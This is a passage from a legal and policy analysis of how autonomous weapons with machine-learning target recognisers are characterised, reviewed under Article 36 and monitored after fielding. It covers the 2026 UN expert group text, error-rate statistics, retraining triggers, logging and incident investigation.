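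Because of the "and/or", a state can meet the third clause without a supervisor. A munition with no radio could meet it by shutting down after ten minutes, and fixed limits on its area and targets would largely satisfy the first clause. The text also called for understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias, which would help when a person is supervising the weapon.

The clause on machine learning is narrow enough to miss some changes in what a weapon attacks. If the mission parameters are "attack one launcher inside this rectangle" and the recogniser learns in operation to classify some vans as launchers, the weapon attacks different objects although its written mission hasn't changed. The word "significantly" is also a problem, because many small changes can add up to a large one, as in the earlier example of the monitor with a running average. The ICRC takes the stricter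 view that a weapon whose functioning can change through machine learning after activation may be indiscriminate by nature.

### What changed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report at the end of its last session in Geneva. With negotiations unfinished on Friday evening, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed to "stop the clock" and reconvene, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. This probably explains why sources give different dates. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) dates the adoption to 4 September, while the campaign group Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

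The table compares the December text with what participants said about the adopted elements.

| Subject | December 2025 rolling text | Elements adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgment |
| Effects | Users can anticipate and control them, and understand them in different circumstances | People can understand the anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the chair |
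| Mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention, including through real-time learning | A clause on parameters that a human has authorised seems to remain |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar | Delegates' statements don't establish the final wording |
| Law that users must follow | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict, according to the chair; only humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch |
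| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |

The chair's summary comes from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. The entry on mission parameters is an inference from a statement Türkiye made on the last evening. Before the session ended, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep both the clause allowing only a human to change the mission and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

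Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These terms weren't in the December text, but they were in a later draft. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 39(c) of the July draft as requiring all four for the weapon's operation and functioning, and urges states to keep that paragraph. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists the July draft under 7 July and a revised one under 3 September, so the terms were added and removed within about nine months.

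Only Human Rights Watch says outright that the four terms were removed, but other evidence supports this. The chair's summary mentions understanding a weapon's use and effects but none of the four terms. Austria complained at the same preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. The terms were therefore probably removed, though Human Rights Watch doesn't say which state asked for this.

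In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final session, most speakers who discussed these terms wanted to adjust or keep them. Australia and Singapore asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" before "predictable". Ukraine, which uses AI-guided weapons in large numbers, called the requirement of predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense". Britain said none of "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had a distinct legal meaning. It understood traceability as the ability to reconstruct a system's data and decisions afterwards, and suggested referring only to explainability.

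Losing these terms would affect monitoring in different ways. Predictability helps a commander decide before launch whether a weapon needs live supervision. Explainability and traceability would help a supervisor or investigator work out why the weapon chose a particular object. A requirement to understand a weapon's anticipated effects can cover predictability, but it doesn't clearly oblige anyone to explain an individual attack.

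Under the adopted definition, a loitering munition that can choose targets alone could count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if its operators normally approve each target. The chair said that the characterisation depends on what a system is "capable of doing", according to the United Nations transcript. The chair also distinguished a category of targets, such as tanks, from a specific group that personnel have picked out, such as one formation. A weapon that chooses among tanks in general falls within the definition. A drone that only holds its lock on one vehicle chosen by its operator probably doesn't, so Article 57 would remain the main rule for the last nine seconds of its flight.

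### What states say about constant control

Türkiye made the clearest statement against a general duty of live control. According to the United Nations, it told the meeting that the references to control and human judgement "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. As a state not party to Additional Protocol I, it said "must" in the text reflected only each state's existing obligations. It didn't accept that the wording represented settled customary law.

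This position conflicts less with the ICRC's than it may seem. The ICRC asks that people be able to supervise a weapon and stop it in time, which doesn't require them to steer it constantly. A supervisor watching several drones, for example, doesn't directly control any of them most of the time. The main disagreement is over whether new rules should require the ability to supervise and stop a weapon or let each state decide when that ability is needed.

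At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control an important means of complying with humanitarian law but said that states should choose the forms and methods of that control, according to the United Nations transcript. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia is a party to the protocol, so its commanders already have a duty to cancel an attack when a mistake becomes apparent.

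American policy accepts human judgement, limits on time and area, and ways to deactivate a weapon, but the United States has also opposed making these standards binding in a new treaty. It has preferred voluntary commitments, such as the political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023. Human Rights Watch names it with Russia among the states that weakened the September text. The American delegation didn't oppose every reference to human limitations, and Britain credited it with a helpful proposal on the link between accountability and automation bias.

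Austria wanted a treaty. Its delegate said that humans "must always remain in control" and that the report had fallen well below Austria's expectations. But Austria considered the text a solid basis for negotiations and warned that another mandate only to discuss the issue would solve nothing, according to the United Nations.

The ICRC likewise supported immediate negotiations and asked for two restrictions that the July draft lacked. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The other would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. This second restriction would reduce the need for live monitoring because such objects rarely become civilian between launch and impact, although a supervisor might still have to watch for people near them.

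### The mandate of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference took up the report in November. Before the conference began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. A majority of the convention's parties supported negotiations, but the conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for preventing stronger language.

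On 21 November, the parties agreed on a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Anews reports that a group of governmental experts will develop it and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the possibility of a legally binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

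## What a legal review needs to know, before and after fielding

States have not yet agreed on new rules for autonomous weapons, so the main legal check on a new weapon is the review each state conducts itself. Goussac and Liivoja point out in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) that military AI has no international verification system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. If a state's lawyers wrongly assume that a supervisor will catch a recogniser's errors, nobody outside the state is likely to correct them.

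### How a review proceeds

States can choose who conducts an Article 36 review, and some leave it to a standing committee. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes the steps. Reviewers first establish whether the item is a new weapon, means or method of warfare, since Article 36 covers nothing else. They then look for a treaty or customary rule that specifically prohibits or restricts it. If they find none, they check it against general rules, such as the prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and on causing unnecessary suffering. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use and can leave aside possible misuse.

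The legal review of a weapon covers any target recogniser it carries. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that reviewers of a missile system must consider any targeting sensor that is a critical part of it. Buchan would extend legal review to headquarters software that suggests targets, because it directly affects a force's ability to attack even though people make the final decision.

The obligation to review a weapon starts when a state begins to study it and continues until the state adopts it. A state that buys a weapon has to conduct its own review and can't rely on the maker's opinion or another state's approval. This is sensible for recognition software, since the buyer may use it among vehicles and buildings that the seller never tested it on.

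Reviewers can approve a weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over firm ground in good weather, but far less accurately at speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewers could give commanders a checklist to keep it out of conditions where it does badly. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) says that a finding that a weapon is unlawful should overrule any advice in favour of using it. Leaders can still turn down a lawful weapon for ethical or practical reasons.

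Many states seem not to conduct reviews. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to do so, although more than 170 have joined the protocol. The reviews are usually secret. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva at which government experts described their national procedures. Such meetings can help a state set up a procedure, but they don't show how rigorously any state reviewed a particular drone.

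### How the United States does it

The United States has not joined the protocol, but it was reviewing weapons before the protocol existed, and Pentagon policy requires legal reviews. Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the process in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Lawyers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If it passes, they consider restrictions on its use and may recommend training or rules of engagement. For Army weapons, the National Security Law Division, an office under the Army's most senior lawyer, normally conducts the review.

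Few target recognisers would fail those three questions outright. A drone that identifies launchers well in open country and badly in villages is not inherently indiscriminate, so whether it can be used lawfully depends mostly on the restrictions placed on its use. Goussac and Liivoja similarly argue that a robust review of any military AI system has to identify the conditions in which it can be used lawfully, instead of reaching a single verdict from its design.

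### What the reviewer needs to know about a learned component

To set those conditions, reviewers need information that engineers, trainers and the manufacturer hold.

| Subject | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Expected conditions | The terrain, weather, targets and civilian objects that the weapon will meet |
| Error rates | How often it takes a civilian object for a target in each of those conditions |
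| Failure behaviour | What the weapon does if the recogniser is unsure, a sensor fails or the link drops |
| Deception | How an enemy could cause errors, and whether anyone has tested this |
| Monitoring | Whether the link, the runtime monitor and a trained supervisor will be there in use |
| Version | Which version the engineers tested, and who can change it |

Reviewers need separate error rates for different kinds of mistakes, as well as for different places. Labelling an enemy truck as a tank may waste a munition, while labelling a bus as a tank can kill its passengers. Reviewers can't tell from an overall accuracy of 95% how often either mistake happens.

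The entry on monitoring is easy to get wrong because the approval and the weapon's use may be years apart. Suppose a recogniser picks a wrong target in 1% of attacks, and an exercise shows that supervisors stop 60% of those attacks. The reviewer approves the weapon expecting it to hit the wrong object in 0.4% of attacks. If jamming later cuts the supervisors' link on half the flights, the rate rises to 0.7%. If the link never works, the rate is 1%, which is 2.5 times what the reviewer accepted, even though nobody has changed the weapon. A reviewer can avoid this by approving only flights with a working link, or by judging the weapon as if it had no supervisors.

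Buchan thinks technical experts carry a heavy burden in showing that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't show this, reviewers may limit the system to defence or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout its use. If such limits are technically impossible or wouldn't be enough, reviewers may have to reject the system. A munition with no data link can't meet a requirement for direct human control.

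Much of the evidence belongs to private companies. The Lieber Institute's 2025 article says that contracts and proprietary claims can keep a maker's performance data from the state, which still has to do the review. A ministry has the most influence over access to the data before it signs the purchase contract.

A 2019 article on the ICRC's blog expressed confidence that a legal review would identify an AI weapon beyond human control as unlawful. That is plausible if the design includes no way to limit or stop the weapon, but less so if the weapon's recogniser has faults that appear only in untested conditions.

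### How many tests it takes

Buchan warns that a good test record without a technical explanation may reflect luck. Statistics can measure how much luck it would have taken, at least for the conditions in the test. If a recogniser is wrong with probability p, and n trials are independent, then:

P(no errors in n trials) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true error rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no errors in 299 trials is just below 5%. An engineer who sees 299 trials without an error can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without an error.

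The table assumes that a unit can establish what the target really was in 50 engagements a week.

| Trials, all without an error | Error rate shown with 95% confidence | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | below 5.8% | 1 week |
| 299 | below 1% | 6 weeks |
| 2,995 | below 0.1% | 60 weeks |

A single error raises the number of trials needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473, and 473 trials take nearly ten weeks. Even a recogniser with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 299 trials.

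Article 36 sets no maximum error rate or confidence level, so somebody has to choose and defend the 1% and the 95%. A military might accept a higher error rate for a weapon that only attacks ships in an empty sea than for one that flies over a town.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble later use. If only 30 of the 299 took place in villages, those 30 successes show only that the error rate in villages is below about 9.5%. The limit on the overall error rate is also about 9.5% if the 299 vehicles belonged to 30 convoys and the recogniser tends to get a whole convoy right or wrong. Units can also check attacks more easily in clear weather, when another drone can film the target, and the recogniser probably makes fewer mistakes then.

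Engineers can run thousands of stored pictures through a recogniser in an hour, so a shortage of trials needn't delay the first review. At that stage they lack pictures from the war in which the weapon will fight. Field results can supply these, but slowly. At the Hornet's reported rate of about 110 launches a day, an army would launch some 4,600 drones in the six weeks it takes to check 299 engagements. If the true error rate were 1%, about 46 of those drones would have picked a wrong target.

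### When a frozen model needs another review

These results can accumulate if the model is frozen, because every trial concerns the same software. The approval can still go out of date if people use the weapon differently. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) cite Project Maven, an American system that began as a tool for analysing video. Its operators experimented with it, and it came to be used for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and say it should trigger a fresh review. Buchan says a state must also review a weapon again if the state's legal obligations change, for example because it joins a treaty.

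The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons has an unusually full list of changes that require new approval, though the approval is by senior officials and is not specifically the legal review. A variant of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. A recogniser moved from a desert to a city could therefore need new approval even if its parameters stayed the same.

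None of these triggers covers a fault that was there from the start. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, gives the hypothetical example of a drone that kills several civilians over a month because it mistakes them for targets when it sees the pattern of their traditional clothing from a certain angle. Engineers had tested it on regional clothing, but not from that angle. People have now learned about the fault, but the software and its surroundings haven't changed. In another of his examples, officers under pressure write urgent requests to a language model that helps them choose targets. The model then favours speed over accuracy, which nobody had noticed in testing.

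Kwik says most rules on repeating a review wouldn't apply to either case, because they apply only when the system or its use changes. Belgium may be an exception. Kwik quotes a Belgian rule that requires a new evaluation if relevant information emerges after the review. According to the ICRC, Belgium also reviews weapons already in its arsenal if a modification alters their function.

Kwik's remedy has two parts. One, which he calls Iterative Review, makes every approval provisional. The state keeps collecting results after fielding the weapon and revises the approval if they justify a change. In the clothing example, reviewers might forbid using the drone in regions where people wear such patterns. Kwik accepts that revising the approval could take longer than the month in which the deaths occurred.

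The other part, Iterative Assessment in Deployment, is for the units that use the weapon. They look for civilian harm after attacks, tell neighbouring units and headquarters about it, and adjust their next attacks. A commander might stop using the drone, or launch it only after checking that no local civilians are nearby. Kwik would not accept checking only for distinctive clothing, because at that point the reports show who the victims were but not what caused the software's error.

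Sharing reports helps because each unit sees few cases. Suppose ten platoons together normally misidentify one person a month. A platoon with one case has little reason for alarm, since it would have at least one by chance about 10% of the time in any given month. If all ten platoons have a case in the same month, only someone with all ten reports can see that the total is one that would occur by chance about one time in nine million.

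Provisional approval carries a risk that Kwik only partly addresses. Reviewers who know they can revise an approval later may approve a doubtful weapon, and civilians may then be harmed in incidents that more testing could have prevented. Kwik assumes that states act in good faith and have done all the testing the law already requires. He also warns that the work takes money and staff. But without provisional approval, individual commanders would have to deal with a known fault themselves. The platoons in his example might all stop using the drone in time, but a unit in another region could receive the same drone next month with its original approval and no warning.

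### When a retrained model needs another review

Retraining changes the software itself, and an enemy can make it urgent. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a symposium in May 2025 in which the enemy places tyres on its tanks. The attacking side's sensors no longer recognise the tanks, so engineers may need to update the software within hours, while the enemy is already looking for another way to fool the sensors.

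States and lawyers set the threshold for another review in different words:

- Buchan requires a review after a "material change". Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't count, but altering defensive cyber software so that it attacks the enemy's networks would.
- The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, separates significant changes from minor ones that don't affect what the software does in an operation. Vestner and Borgesano suggest using the same test for AI in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025).
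- Britain conducts another review after any change in a system's use or capability.
- In the US Army, soldiers who modify a weapon invalidate its review if they substantially change its intended use or expected effects.

The tyre update is hard to classify under these tests. The drone's intended use is still to attack tanks, which suggests a minor change. But the drone can now attack vehicles it used to ignore, so the update counts as a change of capability under the British test. McKee and Colclough ask the Army to define when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a review.

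The purpose of an update doesn't reliably predict how it will change a learned component. Suppose the old version of a recogniser mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. Engineers retrain it on tanks covered in tyres, and it starts to associate tyres in general with tanks, including those on farm trailers and outside repair shops. If the error rate rises to three in 1,000, then in a town with 5,000 civilian vehicles it would mistake an average of 15 for tanks instead of five. A better trigger for a new review would be a measured change in how the recogniser classifies civilian objects. Engineers could measure this by running both versions on the same pictures, but they would need a lot of them. With 1,000 civilian vehicles, they would expect one error from the old version and three from the new, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, they would expect ten and 30, a difference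 that chance would rarely produce.

A supplier that sends out a new version every week also leaves too little time to collect evidence from the field. Each version has only 50 checked engagements before the next one replaces it. Even if all 50 go well, they show only that that version's error rate is below 5.8%, and the count restarts with the next version.

Reviewers could count results from earlier versions at a reduced weight. If they gave the previous version's results half weight, the one before that a quarter and so on, the total would approach but never exceed 100 trials, however long the weapon stayed in service. That could show an error rate below about 3%, but not below 1%. If they counted old results in full, they would reach 299 trials in six weeks, but they would be assuming that no update had made the recogniser worse, which the review is meant to test.

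Running each new version on recordings of earlier engagements is more promising. If a unit has kept footage of 299 engagements and knows what every target was, engineers can test the new version on all of them in minutes. They must not have retrained the recogniser on the same footage, because it could then have learned those particular answers. They also can't use footage from before the enemy started covering tanks with tyres to test how well the new version distinguishes a tyre-covered tank from a lorry carrying tyres.

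Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, advises manufacturers to deliver test evidence with every update so that the state can review it quickly. The advice is sound, although the article giving this advice also advertises its author's services. The state would still be relying on tests that the manufacturer designed, so reviewers also need some test images that the manufacturer has never seen.

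### Letting lower levels approve updates

McKee and Colclough think the Army's central office can't keep up with battlefield changes, and make three proposals. Lawyers attached to units could write a preliminary review and pass it up for final approval. The Army could delegate some categories of review to the headquarters that runs a theatre of war. It could also set up a faster board at the central office, with AI software that screens and prioritises cases.

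If a central review took two weeks, an army launching 110 drones a day would launch about 1,500 with the software version that can't recognise the tanks. Some of those launches would be wasted, and troops facing the tanks could die as a result. But a faulty update approved in two hours could also reach about 1,500 drones in two weeks if nobody noticed.

The most obvious problem with delegation is a lack of expertise. Buchan doubts that commanders in the field, even with legal advisers, have the technical knowledge to review complex AI systems or can reach the people who do. They may not know every relevant field of international law either. A unit's lawyer also works beside the commander who wants the update quickly, and may feel pressure to approve it. Reviewers in different theatres might reach opposite conclusions about the same software. The screening software could also mistakenly send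 a risky update down the fast route.

Germany offers a partial precedent. It reviews cyber tools while planning an operation, together with the precautions for that operation, and Vestner and Borgesano suggest that AI could follow this model. But cyber tools are often designed for one target, so a mistaken review may affect only one operation, while an update to a recogniser can go to every drone in a theatre.

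McKee and Colclough mention a variant that deals with much of this. The central office would review the basic weapon, and the theatre's lawyers would review only modifications. The central office could add fixed limits, for example that an update may not add target types or make more errors than the old version on 10,000 pictures of civilian vehicles. The theatre's lawyers would then compare test results with those limits instead of having to judge a neural network themselves. Any update outside the limits would go back to the central office. The test pictures would have to include vehicles from that theatre, or an update could pass every test and still be dangerous there.

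### When a model learns in operation

A component that learns in operation can change without an update that anyone could review. Some lawyers therefore propose reviewing such weapons periodically in the field. But Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield, and a periodic review may come only after the weapon has fought using learned behavior that no one had reviewed.

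Field reviews can arguably still be lawful within limits. Each review would have to cover the weapon's current behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. Engineers would restrict its learning to what the review had covered. The weapon could improve how it pursues a fixed goal, as long as this didn't increase the risk of unlawful attacks. For example, it might learn to aim further ahead of a moving vehicle. It would not be allowed to learn to fire closer to civilians than the original review had assumed, even if that destroyed more targets. Any learning that raised the risk to civilians, or created a new kind of risk, would require another review.

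This reading of Article 36 is persuasive because every review happens before the behaviour it covers. It is also technically feasible for some kinds of learning, because engineers can write limits such as a maximum aiming correction or a minimum distance from a known hospital as numbers, and a verified controller can enforce them whatever the component learns.

The argument is much harder to apply to target recognition. The weapon would have to stop learning, or trigger a review, once its risk to civilians had increased. To detect that increase, it would need information it doesn't have about which of its targets were really civilian. Limiting how far its parameters may move wouldn't help much, since a small change can alter how a network classifies some objects, while a large one may not. Small changes can also add up, so reviewers would have to compare the component with the version they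 approved rather than the previous day's version.

Having many drones makes this harder still. If 100 drones learn separately, they become 100 different versions, and showing that each has an error rate below 1% would take 29,900 checked engagements in total, or nearly 12 years at 50 a week. The drones could share one model and update it together, but then one bad update would affect all of them.

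A munition that learns during a ten-minute flight can't be reviewed again before it lands, so the review before launch has to cover everything it might learn on the way. That seems feasible if it learns only to steer or adjust to changing light, but not if it can learn what a launcher looks like. No army is known to use such a weapon, so states can still write a ban on learning new targets in flight into their requirements before anyone builds one.

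### What is required and what is advised

Lawyers agree that parties to the protocol have to review new weapons. They disagree about how much of the rest is law.

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Reviewing a new weapon before adopting it | Obligation for parties to the protocol; official policy in the United States |
| Conducting one's own review of a purchased weapon | Obligation for parties |
| Reviewing a weapon again after a material change | Obligation for parties, on Buchan's reading and in several states' practice; no agreed threshold |
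| Covering what a weapon could learn before the next review | A reading of Article 36 that no state is known to have adopted |
| Reviewing a weapon continuously throughout its service | Not required, according to Buchan; Australia plans reviews of autonomous weapons during service |
| Iterative Review | Recommended; Kwik presents it as a proposal for future law |
| Collecting and sharing reports of civilian harm | Already part of some military doctrine; Kwik recommends doing it consistently |
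| Changing how a unit uses a weapon once its commander knows of a serious fault | Obligation, as part of the duty to take precautions in attack |
| Delegating reviews | Each state's choice, provided the reviewers have the necessary expertise |

States outside the protocol have fewer clear duties. The United States says Article 36 does not reflect customary law. Israel describes reviews as the best way to ensure that its weapons are lawful, but does not call reviews obligatory. Assaad and Dorsey think the duty to review weapons is arguably customary and so binds both states. Buchan is more doubtful, partly because few states are known to conduct reviews.

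Another possible basis is Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. Buchan infers from it a duty to review weapons before fielding, though only for compliance with humanitarian law. Goussac and Liivoja point out that common Article 1 isn't limited to new weapons or to the period before use, which makes it a more natural basis for reviewing systems that change after fielding. In their view, a state must take reasonable steps to prevent violations whether or not it has joined the protocol.

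If they are right, a state that learned its recogniser was classifying ambulances as launchers could hardly justify keeping the old approval. But common Article 1 sets no timetable or error rate and does not define a significant update, so each state would still have to decide when its evidence was too old or too limited.

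## The records, equipment and staff that monitoring requires

To judge whether its evidence about a weapon is out of date, an armed force needs records of which software each weapon carried, what that software did and what the target really was. It also needs people with the time and authority to act on those records.

Armed forces publish little about who does this work, so the last column of the table is only one workable arrangement.

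| Part | Legal reviewer's question | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Version records | Is this the software we approved? | A central technical office, with the supplier |
| Onboard log | What did the recogniser output, and what did the weapon do next? | Unit technicians |
| Telemetry | Did the supervisor have a working link and a view of the target? | The launching crew |
| Mission data store | In what conditions do units really use the weapon? | Data engineers at headquarters |
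| Ground truth | How often is the recogniser wrong? | Analysts and investigators from outside the launching unit |
| Drift reports | Do the test results still apply here? | Data engineers, with the test staff |
| Incident reports | Has anyone seen a failure that we didn't foresee? | A safety office that accepts reports from any crew |
| Power to restrict or withdraw | Who can enforce our conditions, and how fast? | The theatre commander locally, and the approving authority everywhere |

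### Which software was on board

Engineers can calculate a fingerprint, called a hash, of each finished version of a model. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and changing one parameter gives a completely different result. A drone can calculate its own model's hash at start-up and send it to the crew. If it differs from the hash recorded in the approval, the crew knows before launch that the model is not the version the reviewers approved.

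Besides the fingerprint, the version record has to list the training pictures and their labels, the alarm thresholds, the test results and the person who approved the release, so that engineers can explain how the model came to behave as it does. Without the list of pictures, engineers can't trace a fault to wrong labels, and testers can't be sure that their test pictures were new to the model. Federated learning, which Scaleout uses, makes this harder because the footage stays at the site that collected it. If a site deletes its footage, nobody can fully reconstruct why the shared model changed.

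The armed force also has to know which version of the model each drone carries. If it has 5,000 drones in store and a technician needs five minutes to reload each one, replacing a faulty model takes about 417 hours of work, or about 21 hours for a team of 20. An order not to use that version in towns could reach most crews within minutes, so a commander would normally restrict the weapon's use first and replace the model afterwards.

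### Logs and the data budget

A useful onboard log contains every detection with its time, position and confidence score, any alarms, and the orders the drone received. Developers can retrieve the whole log from a drone that drops its explosive and flies home, but with a one-way munition they have only what it transmitted before impact. The enemy sometimes recovers more data than the munition transmitted, as Ukrainian investigators did from the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia.

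Video takes up most of the space. For a 30-minute flight at 4 Mbit/s:

4 Mbit/s × 1,800 seconds ÷ 8 = 900 MB, or 0.9 GB

A force that flies 1,000 sorties a day would therefore collect 0.9 TB a day, or about 330 TB a year, which fits on a few dozen ordinary hard disks. Sending the data back from the front is harder, because it would fill an 83 Mbit/s link day and night. Watching the video is harder still, because each day's flights produce 500 hours of it, which would occupy 63 people on eight-hour shifts.

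If the force keeps only the telemetry and the last 30 seconds of video, each flight takes about 17 MB and the daily total falls to 17 GB. One person could watch all the clips in a little over eight hours. But the clips would leave out earlier events, such as a vehicle driving out of a hospital gate. Keeping the full video of one flight in 20 would add about 45 GB a day. The force should choose those flights at random, because saving only flights with alarms would miss most of the recogniser's confident mistakes.

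Compressed video also differs slightly from the picture that the recogniser processed, so engineers need the original frame to repeat its calculation exactly. A frame of 640 by 640 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes up 1.2 MB. A munition could send it in 2.5 seconds over a 4 Mbit/s link, but would need 16 minutes at 10 kbit/s. On a slow link, the best final message is probably the model's fingerprint, the time, the position, the label, the score and a small compressed picture. Engineers can rerun the recogniser on that picture, although it may give a different answer.

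### Finding out what the target was

Armed forces already assess damage after many attacks. Kwik notes that NATO's targeting cycle ends with an assessment phase, which measures whether an attack had the desired effect and whether more action is needed. This assessment supplies ground truth only if somebody also establishes what the attacked object was.

To identify the object that was hit, analysts can use another drone's footage from before the strike, satellite pictures, intercepted radio messages, witnesses, or soldiers who reach the site. They should do this before they see the label it was given, because somebody who has just read "launcher destroyed" may see a launcher in the wreckage.

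A false identification made from overhead video can go uncorrected for a long time. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US personnel had followed a white car for hours and believed it carried explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and reporters who visited the site and obtained security-camera footage found that he had been loading water containers. The Pentagon admitted the mistake 19 days after the strike. People misjudged the car, and no learned recogniser is known to have been involved, but the same kind of outside evidence would be needed to expose a recogniser's error.

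Often nobody can visit the site of an attack, and the sites that people can visit are not typical. For example, an army might make 400 attacks in open country, where its recogniser is wrong 2% of the time, and 600 in villages, where it is wrong 10% of the time. If analysts can check 80% of the attacks in open country but only 10% of those in villages, they will find about 12 errors in 380 attacks, a rate of 3.3%. The true rate is 6.8%, or 68 errors in 1,000 attacks.

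They can correct for this by weighting each place by its share of the attacks:

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%

The correction works only if the village attacks that investigators checked resemble the ones they didn't. This condition fails if, for example, investigators can reach only villages that their own side has captured, or if they investigate only when somebody complains.

Such gaps can be large. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq by the American-led coalition against Islamic State. In the areas they surveyed systematically, one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The figure covers civilian deaths from every cause, so it doesn't measure misidentification, but it suggests that an armed force's own records can omit most of the harm.

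### One mistake, from the log to a corrected model

An imaginary case shows how the records, equipment and staff work together. A munition carrying version 12 of a recogniser identifies a vehicle in a town as a launcher, with a confidence score of 0.95, and hits it. Before impact, the munition sends its fingerprint, its position and one original frame. That afternoon an observation drone films the wreck, which looks like a lorry with a cylindrical water tank, and the crew files an incident report. Without waiting for an explanation, the theatre commander forbids munitions with version 12 to attack in towns unless an operator has approved the target.

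Investigators from outside the unit compare the munition's last position with the wreck's location and conclude that it hit this vehicle. They run version 12 on the saved frame and get the same label and score, so the recogniser made the mistake and the guidance software correctly followed its label. Version 11 labels the same frame "truck", which means the latest update introduced the fault.

The version record shows that engineers had added 300 pictures of launchers carrying cylindrical missile containers and no pictures of tanker lorries. To test whether this explains the error, the investigators run both versions on 200 pictures of tanker lorries. Version 11 misidentifies three of them as launchers, and version 12 misidentifies 46. The investigators can now send this finding to every unit with version 12.

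They also search the mission store for earlier victims. Version 12 has attacked 90 "launchers", and seven of the clips show a vehicle with a similar outline. Other evidence confirms that three of the seven were launchers and two were civilian lorries. The investigators can't identify the other two, and the report should count them as unknown, not as successes.

The legal reviewer withdraws version 12 from towns altogether, and crews there go back to version 11. Engineers train version 13 with pictures of tanker lorries and test it on 200 pictures they kept out of training. It mislabels one, but with so few pictures the true error rate could still be above 2%, so the reviewer approves version 13 for towns on condition that an operator checks every target. Technicians load it and record its fingerprint.

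Nobody would have opened an investigation without the observation drone. If the frame had not been saved, the investigators would have known that a lorry had burned but not whether the recogniser or the guidance had failed.

A restriction like this one works because people can say where the fault appears. Kwik describes a hypothetical AI targeting adviser that reacts to the urgency of officers' messages. Telling the officers to write calmly would be a weak remedy because, as he points out, a model that can infer urgency might react to other moods too. He considers withdrawing approval of the model a reasonable response.

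### What the published rules require

Official documents already cover much of this. The Pentagon's Responsible AI toolkit is a set of checklists for project teams. Its section on systems in use, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, covers continuous testing, drift, misuse and operators' loss of skill. Under this guidance, teams should have procedures to deactivate a misbehaving system or return it to an earlier version, and should set conditions for retiring it. They should also record near misses in a shared incident repository so that other projects can learn from them.

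Near misses are especially useful because they should outnumber mistaken attacks. Each time an operator rejects a target that the software proposed, the unit can examine a report of a probable error that killed nobody. A weapon that attacks without supervision produces no such reports because no operator reviews its targets.

The toolkit gives no error rates or deadlines. Teams should assess harm "on a regular schedule" and retrain models often enough to keep them relevant. A team could therefore complete every item whether it checked once a year or once a day.

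Britain's rules are firmer about who is responsible. *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's department-wide directive on AI, requires users to take a system out of service if it behaves outside acceptable bounds in operation, until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the department's second most senior civil servant an annual statement on AI ethics, backed by auditable evidence. When a system passes from developers to users, the receiving officer must understand and accept its risks.

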